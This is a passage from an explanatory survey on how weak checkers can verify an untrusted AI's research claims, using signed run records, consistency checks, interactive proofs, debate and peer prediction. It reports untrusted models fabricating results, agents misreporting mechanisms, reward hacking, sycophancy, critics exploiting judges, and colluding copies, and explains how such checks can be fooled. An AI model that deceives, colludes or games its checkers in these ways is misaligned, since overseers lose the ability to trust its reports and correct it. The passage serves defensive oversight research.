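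They set six requirements for any recording system. The system must not change the computation (passivity) or read the dataset (data blindness). It must tie the reported numbers to a particular run (execution-binding), and any later change to the record must be detectable (tamper-evidence). Someone other than the author must hold the signing key (author-key separation), and anyone must be able to verify the record without trusting the author (independent verifiability).

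Their own implementation, K-Veritas, is a program that a researcher starts together with an experiment. It hashes the source files, copies everything the experiment prints, and measures processor and memory use every second. At the end, it sends a hash of the whole record to an outside service, which signs it. The service also registers each run as it ends, including runs that fail, so the record includes the total number of runs. One public record covers a 2-hour-23-minute training run of a 15-million-parameter language model and contains 7,200 hardware measurements.

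K-Veritas is ordinary software, so someone who controls the operating system can feed it false measurements. It also takes the results from whatever the experiment prints, so a program can do real work and still print an invented number. Keita and Homan reply that such a forger would have to do most of the work of real research. That effort might deter a person with a deadline but may not deter an untrusted model trying to get a false conclusion accepted. The signed record includes the source code, so a checker could still find the fabrication by reading or rerunning the code.

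Keita and Homan expect it will take three to eight years to make such records compulsory. They take seriously the objection that a single signing service would have too much power over which results people believe, and they want several independent services in the long run. A developer could adopt the system much sooner for its own untrusted models, because it can refuse any result that arrives without a record.

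### What a confirmed computation proves

At best, these methods establish that the stated program ran on the stated data and produced the stated numbers. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a badly controlled experiment remains bad even if its numbers are real. SciCheck also lets scientists explore without recording anything until they post a blueprint, so a scientist could try twenty runs and have only the most favorable one verified.

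In the running example, the developer could be certain that the training method ran as described and that the number of deceptive answers fell from 150 to 120. But if all 500 questions were about geography, the result would be weak evidence about whether the small model lies about its own actions. The untrusted model might also have left out a comparison with ordinary training of the same length, which might have reduced deception just as much. Rerunning the experiment would not reveal the omission, because the comparison was never part of the program.

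## Checking a model's answers against each other

Many claims don't come from a computation that a checker could rerun. The untrusted model might predict that its training method will still work on next year's models, or explain why it works, and the checker may be unable to tell whether either statement is true. It can still notice when two of the model's answers can't both be right. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) imagine a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team can't win the cup without doing so. If it answers 40%, at least one forecast is wrong, although the checker can't tell which.

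Checking a model's answers against each other suits a weak checker because the checker only has to know how the questions are related, which is often obvious even when the answers are not.

### Program checking

The exact version of this idea comes from software. A programmer can rarely prove that a complicated program is correct, so Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, proposed checking its answers one at a time. Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, describe this as an application of interactive proofs. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* gives two conditions that a program checker must meet. The first, completeness, is that the checker always accepts the program's answer if the program is right on every input. The second, soundness, is that the checker rejects the program's answer on the current input with very high probability if that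 answer is wrong. The checker may run the program on other inputs, but its own work must take less time than solving the problem, since otherwise it could solve the problem without the program.

A well-known example is the test for matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. A matrix is a table of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. Suppose the untrusted model multiplies A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and returns C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry should be 50.

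The checker picks a random list *r* of two digits, each 0 or 1. It multiplies B by *r*, then multiplies A by the result. It also multiplies C by *r*. If C is the true product of A and B, the two final results must match.

| Random list *r* | A × (B × *r*) | C × *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Mismatch |
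| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Mismatch |

Two of the four possible lists expose the error, so one round misses it with probability 1/2. The probability is never higher than that, whatever the size of the matrices and however the model chose the false entries. Suppose an entry in C is wrong, and every digit of *r* is fixed except the one that multiplies that entry's column. Changing the remaining digit from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in the entry's row. The gap can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values, so at least half of all lists expose the error. With a fresh random list each time, a wrong product passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

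Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method, while checking the product with 20 rounds of Freivalds's test takes about 60 million. If one of the product's million entries were wrong, recalculating 60 entries at random would find it with a probability of only 0.006%. A single round of Freivalds's test would detect the error at least half the time, because each round can draw on every column.

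Freivalds's checker can calculate A × (B × *r*) without help. The guarantee is weaker if the checker can use only the program's own answers. Suppose a program is meant to multiply numbers by 3. The checker could pick two numbers at random and confirm that the program's answers for them add up to its answer for their sum. But a program that multiplies by 4 would pass every time. It would answer 8 for 2, 20 for 5 and 28 for 7, and 8 + 20 = 28.

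The MIT lecture notes *Linearity Testing* describe a test of this kind by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld for functions on strings of bits. It checks whether a function is linear, meaning that its values for two inputs always add up to its value for their sum. A theorem in the notes implies that a function that fails the test only 1% of the time agrees with some linear function on at least 95.5% of inputs. That linear function may not be the one the programmer wanted.

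These tests have calculable error rates because an exact equation connects each answer with a very large number of others, and the checker chooses at random which ones to compare. Nobody can write such an equation for a question like "Does this training method make the small model less deceptive?" The checker can ask related questions, but there is no theorem about what share of them would expose a false answer. A contradiction still proves that at least one answer is wrong, but nobody can calculate how much more the checker should trust the answers if it finds none.

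### Forecasts that must add up

Fluri and colleagues applied the idea to forecasting questions, whose answers nobody could yet know. They gave two OpenAI language models 380 of these questions, with variants that allowed four kinds of check. They scored each violation from 0 to 1, and the table shows the share of cases that scored above 0.2.

| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
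| Negation | The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A forecast world record never gets worse in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of B times the chance of A given B | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the large violations. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the first three checks but only slightly better on the last, which suggests that more complicated checks may keep finding errors for longer as models improve.

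The same study found contradictions in a program that was far better than any human. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't affect who should win. But rotating or mirroring changed Leela's score by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. An amateur could recognise these errors without being able to say which score was right. A search program that looked for large contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so a checker should search for contradictions, not just sample positions at random.

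In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the list to ten checks and measured every violation by the guaranteed profit from betting against the model. Suppose the untrusted model gives its training method a 60% chance of passing an outside test and also a 60% chance of failing it. If the model will bet at those odds, a trader can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the method passes and one that pays $1 if it fails. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens.

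In the measure that Paleka and colleagues use, the model's odds move as the trader bets, so the profit is smaller. If the model gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, the guaranteed profit in dollars is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

For probabilities of 50% and 60%, the trader makes about one cent by moving the odds to about 45% and 55%. For 89% and 1%, whose sum is also ten points away from 100%, the profit is almost six cents, because the same gap matters more when one of the forecasts is close to 0% or 100%.

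Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of one cent or more as a failure, and o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of negation checks on questions from forecasting websites. A rule that rejected every failing pair would have discarded more than half of its forecasts, whether or not they were honest. Current models may do much better, but a protocol would still need to tolerate some harmless variation.

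More consistent models were usually more accurate, but the relationship depended on which consistency check was used. The best indicator of accuracy was a check that the chance of one event, times the chance of a second given the first, equals the chance of both. The correlation between violations of this rule and forecasting error was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the negation check, which tests whether the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, perhaps because a model can pass it without knowing anything. A model that always answers 50% passes every negation check but fails the other check, because 50% of 50% is 25%. Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited selection of forecasters, and better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. None of the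 models had any evident reason to mislead the researchers, so the correlations may not hold for a model that does.

### Claims that contradict the model's own data

A checker can also compare a model's explanation with the data the model collected. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave AI agents a simulated particle detector and asked whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons. In 7 of 28 attempts, the agent's result held up where the agent had tested it, but the agent gave an explanation that contradicted the data it had collected or went beyond what the data supported. This happened in 4 of 20 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 by two Gemini 2.5 models.

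Three agents made the same mistake of concluding that light from electrons begins more sharply than light from muons. With the detector 10 metres away, they had found that 92% of the light from electrons, but only 69% from muons, arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. But in the same data, 37% of the light from muons and only 17% from electrons arrived in the first billionth of a second. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones had stretched the events so that most of the light fell into the first quarter.

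Eulig's main check turns an explanation into a prediction about conditions that the agent didn't use as evidence. For example, one agent argued that light from electrons is always more spread out in time, but its own table showed the reverse at 20 and 25 metres. This check caught four of the seven bad explanations. Catching the other three required recalculating with a better measure, which a checker can do only if somebody already knows that measure, and on a new scientific question possibly nobody does.

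An agent that was honest about one piece of evidence was not always honest about the next. Eulig gave five agents a hint that was partly false, and all five rejected the false part because their data contradicted it. One of them then defended its preferred measure by claiming that light from muons was naturally spread over 10 to 15 billionths of a second, although its own figure at 10 metres was 6.73 billionths. The study covers one simulation, and Eulig alone classified the attempts, so it shows that such errors occur but not how common they are.

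The developer in the running example could use the main check with little work. Suppose the untrusted model explains that its method taught the small model to admit ignorance. If so, answers such as "I don't know" should be more common in the second round. If the log contains just as many of these answers in the first round as in the second, the explanation is wrong, even if the fall from 150 deceptive answers to 120 is real.

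### When opposite conclusions both pass

Barstad's proposal applies a similar test to the standard people use to judge arguments. AI systems would break each argument into small steps, and a scoring program would rate the argument, partly by predicting whether human reviewers would agree with each step. Other AI systems would then look for two high-scoring arguments with opposite conclusions. If they found such a pair, the developer would reject the scoring program without having to know which conclusion was true.

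Many ordinary standards would fail this test. For example, some of the 2,430 versions of Vaccaro's anchoring experiment showed anchoring and others showed the reverse, so a standard that accepted any single well-designed version would accept opposite conclusions.

A critic objected that a standard can pass Barstad's test without rewarding truth. For instance, a scoring program that gave high marks only to arguments in favour of the untrusted model's method would never approve two opposite conclusions about it. Barstad agrees that the test is necessary but not sufficient, and proposes restricting how AI systems may write the scoring program. It would have to be short, use only a limited set of general questions about each step, and work without information about what the whole argument is meant to prove. This would leave little room for a hidden preference. Barstad compares a program with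 such a preference to a bowl that holds water except on Sunday afternoons, which is harder to make than one that always holds water. AI systems would also look for two permitted scoring programs that approve opposite conclusions. Finding such a pair would show that the restrictions were too loose.

The bowl argument is plausible for biases that need special exceptions, but less so for mistakes that reviewers share. If most people find a certain kind of false step convincing, a short and general program could approve it every time. The critic also asked why restrictions written by people would help on subjects those people don't understand. A failed search for opposite arguments also means little unless the AI systems searched hard. Barstad intends the scheme for future superhuman systems, and there seems to be no experimental evidence yet on whether the restrictions would work.

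### False stories that fit together

Consistency checks detect only contradictions, so a false account can pass if all its parts agree, as with the program that multiplies by 4. Systematic errors can also pass because they are often consistent. If the grading program in the running example treats every evasive answer as honest, the figures will add up for every topic and every rewording of the question.

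Consistency is especially easy for a model that follows a simple rule. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, it contradicted itself much less than it had on forecasts. They found only 78 suspects (5%) whom it refused bail but would have released if their criminal record had been worse. This is probably because each case contained only a few facts, so the model could apply a simple rule. As they point out, that rule was not necessarily legally correct.

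They also suggest that consistency checks could expose lies, assuming it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. This is reasonable for people, who have to remember what they said and work out what else would be true if the lie were true. A capable model can keep a transcript of its answers and derive each new one from the same false premise, so the assumption becomes less reliable as the model's capabilities move further ahead of the checker's.

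### Training a model to agree with itself

A developer that finds contradictions may want to remove them through training. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how this affects models with bad habits. They produced 108 such models by training open models to have one of four bad habits. They then applied seven methods that train a model to give similar answers across related prompts or repeated attempts, or to learn from answers it has chosen or revised. None of these methods needs anyone to supply the right answer.

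Across all seven methods, the training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment (broader misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour) in 72%. But it reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, in only 25% of runs, and usually made it worse. It increased reliance on accidental patterns in the training data about as often as it reduced it. One method, which trains the model's internal activity to stay the same when a prompt contains a misleading cue, lowered the rate of reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19.

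Africa and Mani think the difference depends on how stable each habit is. The sycophantic models kept producing the same kind of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms, so training a model to agree with itself would strengthen sycophancy and disrupt reward hacking. This can't be the whole explanation, because training models on one of their own answers to each prompt, without selecting it for consistency, also reduced reward hacking and didn't increase sycophancy. Some of the reduction in reward hacking may therefore come just from retraining on the model's own answers.

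The harm also varied between models. In the Llama models, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in versions without instruction training but hardly changed in versions with it. Africa and Mani note that earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with some of the same methods, in models whose usual answers were not sycophantic. Africa and Mani didn't test models that hide their aims from their developers, but they expect such deception to be coherent, in which case consistency training might strengthen it.

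Even without this risk, removing contradictions doesn't make the remaining answers true. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. This didn't reliably improve accuracy or performance on checks left out of the adjustment. A developer should therefore keep some checks out of training and retest the model afterwards for the habits that training might have strengthened.

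### When more questions make lying harder

An extra question makes a lie harder to sustain if the answer commits the model to something new that the checker can compare with an independent fact. Suppose the untrusted model falsely claims that only 120 answers in the second round were deceptive. Asking for the total in twenty different ways adds almost nothing. If the checker asks for totals by topic, the model only has to invent numbers that add up. Asking which 120 answers were deceptive is much more useful, because the checker can then spot-check individual answers. If each of 20 questions has an independent 10% chance of exposing the lie, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 88%. If all 20 are rewordings of one question, the chance stays at about 10%.

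Predictions are useful for the same reason. A checker that can't judge a forecast for 2035 can ask what the model's reasoning implies about an experiment due next week, and record the answer before the experiment runs. A false theory with many consequences will then be hard to defend for long.

Asking more questions does little to expose a lie that is consistent with the model's other answers. For example, the untrusted model might conceal that its method causes harm in one rare situation while answering every other question truthfully. Lying is also easier if the model knows which questions are coming or can see its earlier answers, so the checker should choose questions unpredictably and can put related ones to isolated copies of the model.

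## Questioning separate copies and rival models

If a checker splits its questions among isolated copies of a model, each copy must answer without knowing what the others were asked, so it can't fit its answers to theirs as a single model that saw every question could.

Suppose the untrusted model claims that it ran experiments A, B and C in two sessions, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. Each experiment needed the same machine for a whole session, so only two could have run and the claim is false. If the checker asks one model when any two of them ran, the model can name a different session for each without contradicting itself.

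Now suppose the checker puts one question each to two isolated copies. It asks the first about a random experiment and the second about either the same experiment or the next one in the cycle A, B, C, A. Answers about the same experiment must match, and answers about different experiments must differ. The copies can be sure of matching on the same experiment only if they use the same timetable. But any timetable puts two of the three experiments in the same session, so the copies give matching answers when the checker asks about that pair, which exposes the lie. Whatever strategy the copies prepare, they fail on at least one of the six equally likely pairs of questions, so their chance of passing 25 rounds is at most (5/6)²⁵, or about 1%.

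It's obvious without this method that three experiments don't fit into two sessions. But the same questions could also expose an impossible timetable of thousands of experiments, although any one round might be much less likely to catch it.

### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof can work even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Suppose a prover claims that two networks of points and links are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The first network is a ring of six points, and the second is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six links, and every point has two links, so simple counts don't distinguish them. Each round has four steps.

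1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks.
2. It gives the points random new names and sends the prover the list of links.
3. The prover replies with the network it thinks the list came from.
4. The checker compares the reply with the coin.

An honest prover always passes, because it can follow the links from any point and see whether it returns after three steps or six. If the claim were false and both networks were rings, the list would look the same whichever one the checker had chosen. The prover could only guess, so it would pass all 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰. The checker never has to compare the networks itself, which can be hard when they are large.

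In general, completeness and soundness each have an error rate, ε<sub>c</sub> and ε<sub>s</sub>, which must add up to less than 1. The checker accepts a true claim from an honest prover with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>c</sub> and rejects a false claim from any prover with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>s</sub>. In the network example, ε<sub>c</sub> is 0 and ε<sub>s</sub> is 1/2²⁰.

Adi Shamir's theorem, published in 1992, identifies exactly which problems one prover can help with:

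IP = PSPACE.

IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an interactive proof whose checker runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding which player wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

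With two provers who can't communicate during the questioning, the class becomes larger, as far as anyone knows. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991 that

MIP = NEXP.

MIP is the class of problems that have a proof of this kind with several provers. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. One example is whether a valid timetable exists for a set of experiments that is too large to list and is described by a short program instead. Such a timetable would be too long for the checker to read.

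The second prover helps because it has to answer without seeing the rest of the conversation, so its answers act like entries in a table fixed in advance. The checker can spot-check the table without reading it all, whereas a lone prover could change the entries after each question.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) applies the reasoning about repeated rounds to conversations between language models. If a false claim gets through each round with probability at most *q*, it survives *T* rounds with probability at most *q*<sup>*T*</sup>. When *q* is 80%, the claim has at most about an 11% chance of surviving ten rounds. The checker must be able to recognise errors, and the paper acknowledges that a language model may not be able to. If the checker can't detect a particular falsehood, *q* is 1 for that falsehood and extra rounds don't help.

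### Learning what to ask

In a classical interactive proof, a person has to design the checker's questions. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) studied whether a weak model could learn what to ask by training with a strong one. The checker was rewarded for correct decisions, and the prover was rewarded when the checker accepted a claim, whether or not it was true. They compared several arrangements, including a single message from one prover, a conversation with one prover, conversations with two isolated provers, and a debate between two provers.

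In a small test, the checker had to decide whether two networks of about ten points were the same, and its design limited how well it could do alone. It became almost perfect after learning to converse with one prover, but the other arrangements didn't help. A good strategy is to pick a point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. The checker can't do this if it can't send messages, and learning to do it was harder with two provers. An arrangement that is stronger in theory can therefore do worse in practice.

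In a more realistic test, GPT-4o-mini judged whether Python programs met their specifications, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Conversations with one prover or two isolated provers improved accuracy by around 11% over a checker trained alone. With two isolated provers, the checker also had the fewest programs that it misjudged in all ten attempts. However, a change in the training method greatly improved the checker trained alone, so part of the 11% may reflect a weak baseline.

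### Debate

The proof that IP = PSPACE works only if someone can write the problem down exactly. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that it fails when a computation has to consult something nobody can write down, such as human judgment. Adding a second prover who argues the opposite side solves this problem. This is one reason for interest in debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their judges.

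Debate reduces a long argument to one disputed step, much as refereed delegation does for a computation. In the running example, one model defends the claim that deceptive answers fell from 150 to 120. Its opponent replies that the second round was graded too leniently. When the first model defends the grading, the opponent points to answer 217, which the grader marked as honest although it contradicts the small model's internal knowledge. The judge then has to examine only that answer instead of all 500.

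In theory, the judge needs to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of *s* elementary operations can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of a suitably designed debate. For a million operations, that is 23 bits. The result assumes both debaters play perfectly.

Real debaters may be unable to find a flaw they know exists. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is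 false, but would have to factor the number to know which. The opponent loses if it picks a range without a factor.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way for the opponent to win without finding the flaw. The prover still breaks its claim into parts, but the opponent, called the estimator, only has to give the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks one part, bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that part down. Each round also tests whether the new probabilities agree with the old one, and human judgment settles the last bet.

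Suppose exactly one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true, but gives a 0% chance that all ten are true. The prover gains little by betting against any of the 90% estimates, because the part it picks is probably true, in which case the estimate was only ten points too low. The estimator therefore rejects the overall claim without finding the false part.

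The method also rejects some correct arguments, because an estimator can defeat a delicate argument by assigning every part a small probability of error. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε. A majority vote in which two thirds of the studies agree has ρ = 4. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right has ρ = 1,000, so mathematical proofs are a poor fit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those in Lean instead.

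The honest prover must also be able to answer every part correctly. If both conditions hold for almost all questions, training that reaches the right equilibrium produces a prover that answers nearly all of them correctly. An honest prover that can find only unstable arguments loses, but the estimator can still defeat false claims. The amount of computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2³<sup>*q*</sup> for *q* parts, which is about a billion for ten parts, so each round can have only a few parts. Three other researchers found and fixed an error in the original main theorem's definition of stability, and they are now co-authors of the paper.

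*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the opponent a simpler choice. The opponent can win the debate by showing that the prover's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, or it can pick a part at random to dispute. Suppose the prover claims that 66 of 99 published studies support a method. If most of the studies don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false and a random pick finds one at least 26% of the time. If the prover claims that only 50 studies support the method, there may be just one false claim, and a random pick would find it 2% of the time. In that case, the opponent should object that the argument is too sensitive.

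If each of three levels has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false part, one debate has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing the lie. About 190 debates would have a 95% chance of exposing it, whereas checking every part at all three levels would take 970,299 judgments. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and playing honestly is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgments without using knowledge of how people make them.

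Stability can also make the second prover unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi designed a proof with one prover for procedures whose result stays the same if a small share ε of the human judgments is wrong. The number of judgments the checker needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε. This method doesn't have to assume that two models are equally capable or that one of them is truthful, but somebody must write out the whole procedure in advance, whereas debaters can break down a claim as they go.

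### Debate with real judges

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps some judges but not others. They had a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. In one arrangement, the stronger model defended its answer unopposed, and in the other, a second copy criticised the answer. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of merely summarising them.

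Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. On the programming problems, a second copy that defended its own answer didn't provide the same benefit. If these results extend beyond problems with checkable answers, a developer with two copies of a model should probably have one look for faults in the other's work.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play both sides in debates about mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to win the weaker judge's approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the model was trained with the correct answers. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge until the researchers limited the length of its messages.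 They expect critics to exploit the judge by default with current models.

People are imperfect judges too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than tossing a coin, and it didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer. The starting point was low because about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

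Looking for inconsistencies may protect people from being misled, but the evidence comes from too few cases to establish much. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), a debater that exploited a cognitive bias won the judge over in 119 of 188 cases (63%), but in only 2 of the 8 cases where the judge decided by looking for inconsistencies.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction tries to give sources a reason to be honest when nobody can check the answer. It rewards each source according to how well its report predicts another source's report. Rewarding sources simply for agreeing doesn't work, because a source with an unusual observation would do better to hide it.

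Suppose two isolated models examine the same training method for flaws. Each has a 25% chance of finding one, which rises to 40% if the other model finds one and falls to 20% if the other finds nothing wrong. A model that has found a flaw therefore still expects the other to report "sound", so rewarding agreement would encourage it to report "sound" too.

Peer prediction converts each report into a forecast of the chance that the other model will report a flaw. "Flawed" counts as a forecast of 40%, and "sound" as 20%. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) gives a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, that can set the payments. For a forecast *p*, it pays 2*p* − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² if the other model reports a flaw and 2(1 − *p*) − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² if it doesn't.

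| Model's own report | Payment if the other reports "flawed" | Payment if the other reports "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Sound | −0.28 | 0.92 |

If the other model is honest, a model gets a higher expected payoff by being honest too, whether or not it has found a flaw. If it has found one, the expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.52 for reporting it and 0.44 for hiding it. If it has found no flaw, the expected payoff is 0.68 for saying so and 0.60 for inventing one.

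But two honest models earn an average of only 0.64 each, whereas two models that always report "sound" earn 0.92, and neither of those two would gain by changing its report alone. For two possible reports and under certain conditions, Kong and colleagues showed how to adjust the payments so that honest reporting earns more than any other stable arrangement. Some later schemes have a different weakness. Under the scheme in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), models that consistently swapped "flawed" and "sound" would earn as much as honest ones. A checker could detect such a swap using a few cases whose answers it knows.

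*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested peer prediction on language models. A small model estimates how likely one model's answer is, then estimates it again after reading a second model's answer. The small model doesn't have to decide which answer is right. The second model's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one, so raising the estimate from 20% to 40% gives a score of about 0.69.

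Researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Further training on peer-prediction scores restored most of the lost accuracy, although the model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the model producing the scores.

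The results are impressive for such a weak checker, but the training scores came from comparing four copies of a model, only one of which was told to deceive. The theorems also cover only models that deceive without colluding, and Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as a challenging problem that needs more research.

### Copies that think alike

Proofs with two provers are the least vulnerable to collusion. The provers may agree on a complete strategy beforehand, so the checker can use two copies with the same dishonest aim, as long as neither copy can find out what the checker asked the other. In the timetable example, perfectly matched copies still fail at least one time in six. The checker has to prevent them from communicating through shared files, memory or tools, which is an engineering problem.

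Copies of one model can give the same false answer without communicating, because they reason alike, so isolating them isn't enough to make peer prediction, debate or a second opinion reliable. Suppose the developer asks two copies separately whether evasive answers should count as honest. Each can work out that "yes" would make the training method look better and that the other copy will probably reach the same conclusion. Asking the second copy then provides as little extra evidence as rewording the question for the first.

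Training may not correct a shared falsehood either. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method related to peer prediction. If every answer in a group is the same, they all receive zero reward, so the group provides no training signal. Schemes that reward closeness to the typical report have a similar weakness because, as *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, coordinated reports can agree and still be biased.

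Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that developers can make collusion very difficult, even among systems far more capable than people. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. A developer can instead use many systems with different training, information and goals, restrict their communication, and give each a single task and little knowledge of the wider situation. The developer can also arrange the work so that even one system that doesn't collude is enough to expose a lie. Drexler adds that developers have practical reasons to do most of this anyway, because varied proposals and independent critics improve answers.

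Suppose each of ten critics has an 80% chance of going along with a lie. All ten will go along with it about 11% of the time if they decide independently, but 80% of the time if they are copies that always decide alike. Carro and colleagues provide some evidence that variety helps. When similar AI judges discussed a case, a minority that started with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority that started with the wrong answer corrected it. In varied groups, the opposite happened.

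Drexler's argument is weaker if the varied systems are less different than they seem. Models from rival companies learn from much of the same text, and some learn from each other's output, so they may share mistakes. They may also share a reason to lie, for example if each expects to gain from looser supervision. Long research projects make isolation harder, since agents that work on the same code for weeks can observe one another's choices. And the most capable model may have no equal, so its critics could miss its best lies.

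A defector also has to convince the checker. If the checker can't tell a real flaw from an invented one, a colluding model can answer a true accusation with a false one. Training can reward invented objections, as Kenton and colleagues' critic shows. Drexler's proposal therefore works best when an accusation leads to evidence a weak checker can confirm, such as a log entry or a failed test.

Opposing rewards could weaken collusion even between copies. Kenton and colleagues instructed both debaters to mislead a weakened judge, then rewarded each for winning. The model that proposed answers soon stopped following the instruction, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak, although its critic kept inventing errors. They call this a mild test because the goal of misleading the judge came only from an instruction. A model that had acquired a lasting goal in training might lose some debates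 to protect a lie that served that goal.

Before relying on agreement between two models, a developer could give both difficult questions with known answers and count how often they make the same mistake. This test would measure shared errors but might not reveal shared aims, because the models may have no reason to lie about those questions.

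## What happened when AI researchers worked under such rules

An August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues seems to be the fullest trial of such rules so far. The researchers had AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, invent training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour. Teams of five agents worked for up to 48 hours on one kind of misbehaviour at a time, in a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and shared their findings on a forum and a leaderboard. The study combined plans fixed in advance, automated reviewers and protected test data, and the researchers counted how often they caught the agents cheating.

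### One cycle of the work

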